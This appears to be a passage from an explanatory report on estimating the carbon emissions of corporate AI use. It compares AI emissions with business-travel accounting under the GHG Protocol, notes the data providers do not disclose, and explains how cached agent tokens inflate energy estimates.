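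Comparing these totals with business travel creates another mismatch. Under the GHG Protocol's supply-chain rules, a company must count all upstream emissions for purchased services, but for flights it need only count emissions from the energy used during the journey. In the example, electricity alone accounts for about 3.5 tonnes, equal to 11 flights rather than 17. A report that shows both figures should therefore also give the AI figure without hardware and training. If the AI figure is based on spending and the flight figure on distance, the result can be nearly four times too high.

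Providers hold most of the missing data. Google is the only leading developer that publishes energy per prompt, and customers cannot link its median to their own model, region or traffic. Amazon and Microsoft give cloud customers emissions reports that do not separate AI services. Many chat assistants report a company's usage in credits or messages instead of tokens. No leading developer discloses how many tokens a model processes over its life. In the example, raising the assumed number from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion cuts training's share of the total from 83 to 5 per cent.

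The default factors can overestimate the energy agents use, because most of an agent's input is cached text, which takes much less energy to process. Applying them to all of Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens gives about 1,030 kWh before building overhead, six times his central estimate of 170 kWh. The method allows a lower factor for cached tokens, but providers have not published one. A company that relies on agents should ask its provider for that factor first, along with the energy per token for its model and the region where it runs.
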